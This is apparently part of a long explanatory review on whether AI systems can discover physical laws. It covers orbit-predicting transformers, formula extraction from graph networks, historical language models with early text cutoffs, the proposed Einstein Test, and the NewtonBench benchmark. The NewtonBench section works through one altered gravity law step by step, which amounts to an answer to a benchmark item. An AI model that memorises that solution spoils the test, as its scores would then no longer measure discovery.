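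All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and PySR returns some short formula for almost any data, including noise. The formulas are better read as a sign that no simple rule describes the network's predictions than as five different theories inside it. Vafa and colleagues carefully write that the network behaves "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

The force test is also inherently difficult because a planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its path, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall alike. No network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two points on each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which visibly move each other. For that transformer, PySR produced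 the formula m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong.

A network can predict well without representing the whole state. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler case, the board game Othello, and almost all of the moves the networks predicted were legal. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks were originally trained only to predict moves, and an approximate board was enough for that.

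Language models that had certainly read about Newton's law did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and ten values of the force, without telling them that the quantity was force. Most of the models' guesses for the other values were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and those models are far behind the best ones of late 2026.

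### Kepler's ellipses inside a network

The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's laws would have been enough to predict their motion, so the network did not have to learn Newton's laws in training.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn the ellipses. They first traced the earlier failure to how the original transformer represented positions. It had to learn from scratch that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stand for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from its tokens, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such an inaccurate map can't calculate distances or their inverse squares.

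They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until planets fell into the Sun or flew away, so they added random errors to the positions during training to teach the network to recover from them. With both changes, the transformer predicted orbits better than the tokenised version.

The last change was to how many past positions the network could see. To predict where a planet goes next, Newton's theory needs only two:

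next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) over the next step. The pull moves it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. To predict this position accurately from only the previous two, a network has to account for the pull.

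Liu and colleagues searched the networks' internal numbers for combinations that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Best match to the force (R²) | Best match to the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a long memory fitted ellipses, like Kepler, and the one with a short memory calculated forces, like Newton. The Keplerian network predicted better, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have rejected the Newtonian network.

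Liu and colleagues call the short memory a mild, general assumption that the near future depends only on the recent past. But the choice of exactly two positions comes from knowing that Newton's law is about acceleration. Recognising that was a large part of Newton's achievement. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers using their method must know in advance what to look for, and that the network never writes out an equation.

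### Disputes about the test

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can overwrite the physics a network has learned, and proposes reading physical quantities from the network without changing it. If that is right, the test by Vafa and colleagues could miss a law that the network contained before fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues reasonably object that finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *MultiEcho* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers vary the physical conditions and record a trained network's full response before deciding which physical quantity to look for.

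Video models provide some evidence that prediction can teach a network more than a collection of special cases. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained six of them to show how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Training rewarded the models only for matching the videos, not for obeying any equation. When the object started from an angle of 60 degrees, five of the six followed the true motion after seeing two seconds of it. Only one, Wan, could do so from a single frame, and it did so in three of four training runs. Wan also coped with new kinds of shaking, new objects and new scenes. We would expect this behaviour from a network that had learned something like a law of pendulums, but it doesn't tell a physicist what the law is.

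A written law also makes it easy to work out what would happen if the law were different. Using the formula for orbits, we can calculate that if gravity were twice as strong, a planet at the same distance would complete its orbit in 71% of the time. A network trained only on our gravity has no input for changing gravity's strength. Wang and Priye (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, warn that learned simulators may keep following the old law when the physics changes, and may also create energy from nothing. They built some general rules into their own model and let it learn the rest. It handled changes to the physical parameters it was designed to represent, but its errors were at least seven times larger for other changes.

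### Getting a formula out of a network

Researchers can design a network so that its parts correspond to parts of a theory, and then extract a formula from each part. Cranmer and colleagues did this with graph networks, which treat a system as a set of bodies with a connection between each pair. One small network, the edge function, calculates a "message" from each body to another. The program adds up the messages that each body receives, just as forces add up in Newton's theory, and a second small network turns the total into an acceleration.

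The messages don't automatically represent forces. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the ones that varied most had almost no relation to the true forces, with an R² below 0.04. Cranmer and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the network to use as few numbers as possible. For gravity-like forces and springs, R² rose to at least 0.97. The penalty failed for electric charges, but limiting each message to two or three numbers, one for each dimension of space, worked.

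Symbolic regression could then find a formula for the edge function alone. This greatly reduces the search. If each of two functions has a billion possible formulas, there are a billion billion pairs to try together, but only two billion formulas to try separately. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the program returned

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂/r³,

where Δx and Δy are the separations in two directions. Dividing a separation by r³ gives an inverse-square force, so this is Newton's law as seen from a tilted direction. Cranmer and colleagues report that the extraction did not always succeed.

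They used the same method to find the dark matter formula that Shalyt and colleagues list among AI's new laws. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. The data were 215,854 halos from a computer simulation of the universe. The formula has two parts:

- e = the sum, over neighbouring halos, of (C₄ + neighbour's mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)
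- excess density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃ × the halo's own mass)

The Cs are constants fitted to the data. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less, which makes physical sense. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand, although that formula had only three constants to adjust.

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the work without the densest 20% of halos, and got a formula of the same form.

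| | Average error on the halos used | Average error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos but much less accurate on unfamiliar ones, which is the best practical argument for extracting formulas. However, the formula summarises consequences of known gravity, which people had programmed into the simulation, so it isn't a new principle of physics.

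### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the real solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of half-hourly positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network had to learn each body's mass as well as the force. PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas for the edge function, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation.

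At first the masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The masses of Mercury and Venus were among the hardest to estimate, since neither planet has moons to pull on.

Lemos and colleagues are open about how much physics they built in:

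- The force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, which is Newton's second law.
- Two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, which is his third.
- Forces act between pairs of bodies and add together.
- The law is the same everywhere in space and in every direction. They achieved the second part by rotating the solar system at random during training.

The network still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. This is a real discovery problem, roughly the one that remained for Newton once he had his laws of motion. But the positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them by fitting a detailed model of gravity to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, so the data were far cleaner than Kepler's.

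The data also contained a trace of general relativity, because NASA's model includes it. Relativity changes Mercury's acceleration by about one part in ten million. The network's average error was thousands of times larger, so PySR could not have detected that Newton's law is only approximate. Even with perfect accuracy, the design could not have produced general relativity, because it allowed only for forces between pairs of bodies, and general relativity does not treat gravity as a force.

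### From equations to predictors

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI in physics has developed in the opposite order from human physics. People first predicted the sky from patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later found principles that explained those laws. The early milestones of AI were programs that find equations, such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy. The most prominent recent systems are predictors such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, which resemble Babylonian astronomy more than Kepler's because they predict from patterns without stating a law.

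They caution that the reversal is a shift in what attracts attention and effort, not a law of how AI must develop, and that work on explicit theories continues alongside it. They also simplify the history of human science. Ptolemy thought his astronomy rested on principles, and James Clerk Maxwell found his equations of electromagnetism with the help of imaginary mechanical vortices that physicists later discarded.

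The argument rests on selected examples rather than a count of papers and depends on which achievements one considers prominent. Shalyt and colleagues' own examples include language models that produced formulas for particle collisions. A physicist can read and check these formulas, even though the models' internal workings are unreadable. The direction of the whole field is therefore less clear than the contrast between BACON and GraphCast suggests.

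Their explanation for the shift is more convincing. According to a maxim in AI research called the Bitter Lesson, methods that use large amounts of data and computing tend to beat methods that rely on human theories. This favours black-box predictors wherever data are plentiful. But new fundamental theories have often begun where physicists had little data or had misinterpreted what they had.

A predictor can also hide the evidence that a new theory is needed. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" to question or prove wrong. For example, a network trained on Mercury's observed positions would learn the orbit with the extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century included, and would predict accurately. Astronomers knew that the 43 arcseconds needed explaining only because Newton's theory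 gave a definite figure without them.

### Whether people have to understand the theory

For many purposes, accurate prediction is enough. A farmer with a good forecast doesn't need the equations of moving air. Shalyt and colleagues add that some subjects may have no simple theory to find. Physicists have often made progress by studying one scale at a time. They can describe a planet's orbit, for example, without knowing anything about its atoms. In much of chemistry and biology, researchers can't separate the scales this way. A protein's folded shape may depend on so many details at once that AlphaFold's predictions are the best anyone will get. Or there may be a simple law of folding that everyone has missed, and AlphaFold's success doesn't help us tell which is true.

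A bolder reply is that AI might develop theories in mathematics that people can't follow but other AI systems can use. Insisting on explanations that people understand could then slow science down. Shalyt and colleagues take this seriously but still want explicit theories that experiments could refute, partly because people can't easily check or correct a system whose reasoning they can't follow. An obscure result may also become clear later. They mention that Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation.

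Whether something is a theory doesn't depend on whether people can read it. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an article about the orbit study, compares prediction to the work of breeders, who improved crops and animals for centuries before Gregor Mendel found the laws of inheritance. Mendel's laws were valuable because they applied to new problems, and a theory that only machines could read might do the same. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, suggests judging AI systems by the simplicity of their theories and the range of things they explain, as well as by their accuracy.

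The orbit transformer also failed by this standard, because it could not use what it had learned about positions to answer a question about forces. A theory of gravity that people couldn't read could still pass that test. But Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known theory to compare with, in this case Newton's. For an unknown theory, Shalyt and colleagues suggest measuring how much a machine's internal description compresses the phenomena it predicts. This could show that a machine had found something important before anyone knew what it was.

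## Can a language model rediscover relativity or quantum theory when the answer is withheld?

The leading language models were trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so asking one of them to invent the theory wouldn't show whether it could have discovered it. To avoid this problem, some researchers train a historical language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. Others test an ordinary model on a discovery that it shouldn't recognise because it is disguised or too recent. Neither approach has produced relativity or quantum mechanics. But the models trained without the answer are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so we can infer little from their failures about what AI could discover.

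### What a model would know in 1911

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed checking whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, 张 reports. He sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

The cutoff year determines how much of general relativity is left to discover. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the principle of equivalence and his prediction that starlight bends near the Sun. A model trained on those papers would still need to find curved spacetime and the field equations. The table compares Hassabis's cutoff with those of three existing historical models, GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and talkie.

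| Text ends | Model or proposal | Already published | Left to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | GPT-1900 | The theory of electricity and magnetism, the Michelson-Morley result, Wien's formula | Quanta, special relativity, general relativity, quantum mechanics |
| 1911 | Hassabis's proposal | Also quanta, special relativity and the principle of equivalence | Curved spacetime and its equations, quantum mechanics |
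| 1913 | TypewriterLM | Possibly also Bohr's atom and the Entwurf theory, both from 1913 | The final equations of general relativity, quantum mechanics |
| 1930 | talkie | Also general relativity and quantum mechanics | Only later discoveries |

### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test, which could use any past breakthrough. It would work as follows:

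- The developers of an AI system give the testers its design and its training procedure.
- A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers make sure it learns from nothing else.
- The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were unable to solve.
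- Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system can design another approach, and the experts have to get that experiment done.
- The test ends when the system presents an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

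Formal equivalence is a sensible standard for quantum mechanics, because Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics would both pass. The rule for ending the test is harsher, because a system fails as soon as it insists on a wrong answer. Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he and Grossmann published the Entwurf equations.

Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues don't say how much time and computing power a system should get, how to choose the experts and the breakthroughs, or how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce. They expect that keeping later information out of the collection will be hard.

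They also warn that the testers' description of the problem could guide the system by drawing attention to facts that seem important only in hindsight. Their own example for special relativity has this flaw. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, but nobody had observed this by 1905. It was a consequence of Einstein's theory, so the question would reveal part of the answer.

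### A model trained on nineteenth-century text

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a simpler version. 张 reports that Hla wanted a model trained only on text from before 1900 to come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He called the project Machina Mirabilis, and its model is GPT-1900.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, gives its size as 3.29 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. It can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which has to cover both the problem and the model's reasoning. Hla trained it in four stages:

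- The model learned to predict the next token in 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
- It continued with a collection of physics texts.
- It learned from examples how to respond to questions about physics.
- It then practised on contradictions, which are observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

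The observations included black-body radiation, radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating box, usually described as an elevator.

The model occasionally gave an interesting answer. On the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This sounds like Einstein's light quanta, but it doesn't give each quantum an energy of hν, which let him predict the energy of the electrons.

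The phrase may not have been original either. In the late 1890s George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and a model trained on physics from that decade could have picked up the idea there. According to 张, the model failed most of the time. It could produce plausible-sounding physics, but it usually imitated the wording of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

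Modern language models also wrote the responses from which GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*. Reinforcement learning is another way modern knowledge can get in, because the grader needs some standard for a good answer. If the grader always scores answers about pulses above answers about waves, the model will learn to talk about pulses whether or not its reasoning supports them.

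Hla also chose the version from the point in training where it scored highest on his physics test, and he has published a later version that did better. Choosing among many versions by how close they come to modern physics also relies on knowing the answer. All this help would have made a success hard to interpret, but it makes the failure slightly more informative, because the model failed despite it.

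### Larger historical models

Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was the largest historical language model its developers knew of in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything up to the end of 1930.

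By then physicists had published both general relativity and quantum mechanics, so talkie can't be used to test whether a model could rediscover them. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions and ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute, but the tests they report are more basic.

In one of them, they measured talkie's surprise at almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte. Surprise is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For example, if a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

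Another test was whether such models could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues showed them a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed one line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing only a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that the model had some understanding of reversing a procedure, which it could not have learned from books about Python. Larger models did better, but progress was slow.

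TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, has a more useful cutoff for this subject. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated between 1700 and 1913. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a possible use for such models, but they mainly tested this one on historical knowledge, everyday reasoning and school science. The table gives some of its results on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren.

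| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | About 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on the harder questions. It would be surprising if a model at this level could invent quantum theory.

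The comparison is a little unfair to the historical models, because the questions are in modern English and some concern science that these models could not have learned. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the language by rewriting a test of everyday reasoning in an older style. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, and the scores of the two modern models fell. So the wording explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

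In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which should be enough to train a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Even that model would be much less capable than the models that now solve research problems in physics.

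### How later knowledge gets in

These models have learned some facts from after their cutoff, which their training data was meant to exclude. An earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents containing suspiciously modern phrases, but it missed some. Modern text can get in when a library's records give the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes.

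Luo and colleagues took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and built a new set of tokens from the old texts because a modern set would contain modern words. TypewriterLM still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to serial publications, whose recorded date may be the year the series began, so later volumes can be mistaken for old ones.

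This kind of error is especially serious in a test about physics, because physicists publish mainly in journals. The American journal *Physical Review* began in 1893. If a library recorded only that date for every volume, the training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include decades of papers on quantum mechanics.

Scanning the text also introduces errors. Older text-recognition software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old documents.

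To measure the leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after it. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and some information not in the question. By this standard, the models got at most 0.1% of the later events right. When the year was not required, the highest figure was 0.9%.

These low numbers don't show that the training text was free of material from after the cutoff. By the strict standard, the best version of TypewriterLM knew only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff, although its training text must have covered many more. It could also have been trained on text about later events and failed to recall them. The test also measures only knowledge of events, and a model might absorb a later idea without knowing when anyone had it.

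A very small leak could matter. A 2,000-token encyclopedia article about relativity would be one part in 27 million of TypewriterLM's training text. The model might learn little from a single article, but testers would struggle to rule it out. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as the collections grow.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a historical model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's responses and another to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this influenced its behaviour, and an earlier version responded in bulleted lists after the process. They hope to use historical models as judges in future.

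Luo and colleagues used a stricter method to train TypewriterLM. Each response it learned from used only words from a single old passage, plus a few common words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, but not the answers. TypewriterLM followed instructions nearly as well as GPT-1900, winning 46.5% of direct comparisons. So developers can avoid much of this contamination without making the model much worse.

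### How much old text there is

Modern models learn from far more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, the small modern model in the table of science scores, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is about 140 times as much as talkie had, 670 times as much as TypewriterLM and 1,600 times as much as GPT-1900. Even the trillion tokens that Levine and colleagues hope to collect would be only about a thirty-sixth of that, and the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed.

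Much of the surviving text is also of little use for physics. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, on subjects from law to literature, and 0.13% comes from scientific papers from the Royal Society in London.

Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned from English texts, but Planck and Einstein wrote their papers in German, and the article on tensor calculus that Grossmann found was in French. A model trained only on English would have to rely on translations and summaries for much of the work that led to general relativity. Levine and colleagues call adding other languages a high priority.

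However, Einstein did not need billions of tokens. Someone who reads 100 books a year for twenty years, at 100,000 tokens per book, reads 200 million tokens. GPT-1900 was trained on over a hundred times as much. The shortage of old text is a problem for present training methods, which need much more text than a person does to reach the same ability.

### Testing modern models instead

Because historical models are so weak, researchers might instead ask a leading commercial model to answer as a physicist would have in 1911. It can imitate the style quite well, but it has been trained on what Einstein published in 1915. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested various models with 866 questions about how people wrote and thought between 1831 and 1930. When the models wrote their own answers, the commercial ones did better than the historical ones. The historical models did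 best only when the test measured the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from recognising the answer. In an early summary of the project, Mishra and colleagues proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, so that a model would have to work out the idea instead of recalling it. This would probably not be enough for relativity, because a modern model is likely to recognise a puzzle about someone in a sealed box who can't tell acceleration from weight, whatever words the puzzle uses.

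The full study used 1,214 recent papers about AI, not physics. It tested open models whose training had ended before the deadline for submitting the papers to a 2025 conference. For each paper, the procedure was:

- One language model turned the paper's summary into a description of the problem, leaving out the solution.
- Another model proposed a solution without searching the web or running experiments.
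- Two critics reviewed the proposal. The first was the same model that wrote it and the second could be a different one. The solver revised its work until both accepted it or it ran out of attempts.
- A language model judged whether the proposal would solve the problem, and whether it matched the published solution.

The models solved more than 70% of the problems by this measure, but matched the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the models were solving problems rather than remembering papers. They also asked 20 AI researchers to compare the models' proposals for newer problems with the published solutions, without saying which was which. The researchers judged the models' proposals to be better solutions in 73.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

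These were judgements of written proposals, so the models didn't have to show that their ideas worked. This matters a great deal in physics, where several theories can solve the same problem. In 1907 the stated problem was to make gravity compatible with special relativity, and several modified versions of Newton's theory did that. A judge who didn't know what came later might have accepted any of them, so a model could have solved the problem without finding general relativity.

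The models also did poorly when a solution depended on an analogy with a distant field. Discovering general relativity required a similar connection, since Einstein had to take his mathematics from a branch of geometry that physicists rarely used.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery as important as special relativity. Researchers could then use a strong model without disguising the problem. But such discoveries are rare, and researchers would have to run the test before the discovery entered the training data of the next models.

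### What the question gives away

In all of these tests, a person who knows the answer writes the question. Wolf wants to see whether a model would ask the right questions by itself, a skill that Shalyt and colleagues also find missing in current AI. A question can supply much of a discovery without containing any modern facts. The table gives examples of what a tester might tell a model.

| What the tester says | What this supplies | What is left |
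|---|---|---|
| Wien's formula fails at long wavelengths | The news that Rubens brought Planck | A new formula, and the idea of energy units |
| Brighter light frees more electrons from a metal but not faster ones | A result that Philipp Lenard published in 1902 | Quanta with energy hν, and the equation for the electrons |
| Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity | Einstein's choice of problem | The principle of equivalence, curved spacetime, the field equations |
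| A physicist in an accelerating box sees everything fall at the same rate | Most of the way to the principle of equivalence | Curved spacetime, the field equations |

A tester can fairly include the information in the first two rows, because Planck and Einstein also got it from other people. Einstein supplied the last two rows himself, so including them gives away part of the answer, and the accelerating box gives away the most. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that the hard part is the jump to those assumptions. If he is right, a prompt containing the box mainly tests whether the model can do the deductions.

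Testers could deal with this by varying how much help they give. They might first ask a model with a 1906 cutoff which problems in physics most need solving, then tell it that gravity conflicts with special relativity, and only then describe the box. They could also mix in problems that led nowhere, such as the mechanical structure of the ether. This would measure how much help the model needed, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

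### How to interpret a pass or a failure

If a model with a 1911 cutoff wrote down the field equations of general relativity and calculated Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century, most physicists would first suspect that later texts had leaked into its training data. Testers could ask the model about the 1919 eclipse, check its working for terms and notation that nobody used in 1911, and repeat the experiment with a separately collected set of texts. The result would also be more convincing if the model had tried wrong ideas along the way and could explain why it rejected them.

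The testers would also have to report the number of attempts. In the Python test, a problem counted as solved if one of 100 programs was right, which is reasonable because a computer can quickly run them all. With 100 proposed theories of gravity, someone would have to choose the right one. If the testers choose it because they recognise Einstein's equations, they have done part of the work. The model would deserve much more credit if it chose the theory itself, using Mercury's orbit.

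A pass that held up under these checks would show that a language model can get from the physics of 1911 to general relativity with very little help from data. That would seriously challenge Zahavy's argument that language models are structurally incapable of the jump, but would not refute it, because the principle of equivalence had already been published by 1911. Success with a 1906 cutoff would come much closer to refuting it.

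A failure is informative only if the model was otherwise capable of the work. One way to check would be to train a second model of the same size on modern text, as Levine and colleagues did for talkie to compare the two on ordinary tests. If the modern model was trained on text about general relativity and still can't follow the argument, the historical model's failure was probably due to its size and training. The failure would be more informative if the historical model could already solve difficult problems in the physics of its own time. GPT-1900 is far below that level, since it did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions.

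## Can AI agents work out the laws of an invented world by experiment?

Historical models have learned too little physics, and modern models were trained on text that includes Einstein's results. Researchers can get around both problems by inventing a law of nature, programming a simulated world that obeys it, and asking a modern model to find the law. The invented law can't have been in the model's training data. The model also has to choose its own experiments, whereas a program such as PySR works from data that somebody else collected.

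The best models can now find many invented formulas by experiment. They do much worse when nobody tells them there is a law to look for, or when they need a concept that nobody has given them.

### Altered versions of known laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changed laws from 12 areas of physics. For example, the speed of sound in a gas is proportional to the square root of the temperature, but one altered law makes it proportional to the temperature itself, so doubling the temperature doubles the speed instead of raising it by 41%.

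Each area has nine altered laws, and each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the agent enters values for the variables and reads off the result. In the other two, the law is only one part of a larger system. For sound, the simpler of these systems is a chamber of gas. The agent chooses the gas, its temperature and the distance to a wall, and learns only how long an echo takes to return. The agent can run ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each. Its answer counts as correct if the formula has the right structure, even if the constants are wrong.

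### Telling two laws of gravity apart

One of the hardest altered laws replaces Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r² with

F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5.

An agent that has read a lot of physics will probably suspect Newton's law first. The table shows what each law predicts, in units where two bodies of mass 1 at a distance of 1 attract each other with a force of 1. In these units, G is 1 and G′ is ¼.

| Experiment | Force under Newton's law | Force under the altered law |
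|---|---|---|
| Both masses 1, distance 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double both masses | 4 | 4 |
| Double only the first mass | 2 | 2.25 |
| Triple only the first mass | 3 | 4 |
| Cut the first mass to a thousandth | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| Double the distance | 0.25 | 0.354 |

Doubling both masses doesn't help here, because m₁m₂ and ¼(m₁ + m₂)² both equal m² when both masses are m. An agent that always kept the masses equal could run a hundred experiments at this distance and only become more confident in the wrong formula. The best test of the masses is to make one of them very small. With masses of 1 and 2, the formulas give 2 and 2.25, which a single reading might not separate if measurements are off by 10%. With masses of 1 and 0.001, they give 0.251 and 0.001, which a single reading will easily separate.

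The agent still has to find the right law after rejecting Newton's:

- Doubling the distance multiplies the force by 0.354, which is 1/2^1.5, so the force falls off as r^1.5.
- When the first mass is 1, 2 and 3, the force is 1, 2.25 and 4. The square roots of these are 1, 1.5 and 2, which go up in equal steps, so √F = ½(m₁ + 1).
- When the second mass is 2 instead of 1, the square roots become 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Adding a unit to the second mass has the same effect as adding one to the first, so the 1 in the formula was the second mass.

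### Scores, noise and code

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the 11 models in the original study, finding the right law in 72.9% of tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 65.0%. For the hardest laws in the most complex systems, these scores fell to 29.9% and 13.9%, and no other reasoning model reached 5%. The models did worst on altered versions of the Bose-Einstein distribution, averaging 18.1%. The unaltered formula, 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), is Planck's formula for the average energy of an oscillator, divided by the energy of one quantum.

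Random measurement errors made the tasks much harder. Even the lowest noise level that Zheng and colleagues tried, 0.0001, cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15%.

Letting the models write and run code helped the weaker ones, which made mistakes in arithmetic, but slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-5's overall score fell from 72.9% to 69.6%. The smaller GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code to fit formulas and only 2% to test hypotheses. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a strong model with a fitting tool settles too early on a formula that is nearly right, though they caution that their evidence is only correlational.

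Agents can also do better by keeping more careful records. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. In 25.1% of the runs, the model made claims that its data did not support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. Yu and colleagues then made the agent maintain a tree of hypotheses, list the evidence for and against each one, and review the whole tree before submitting an answer. The share of runs with the second kind of error fell to 9.5%, and the model's benchmark score rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. With the same method, Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 72.1%, about the same as GPT-5 a year earlier, but it found only 16.7% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems.

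### The Albert benchmark

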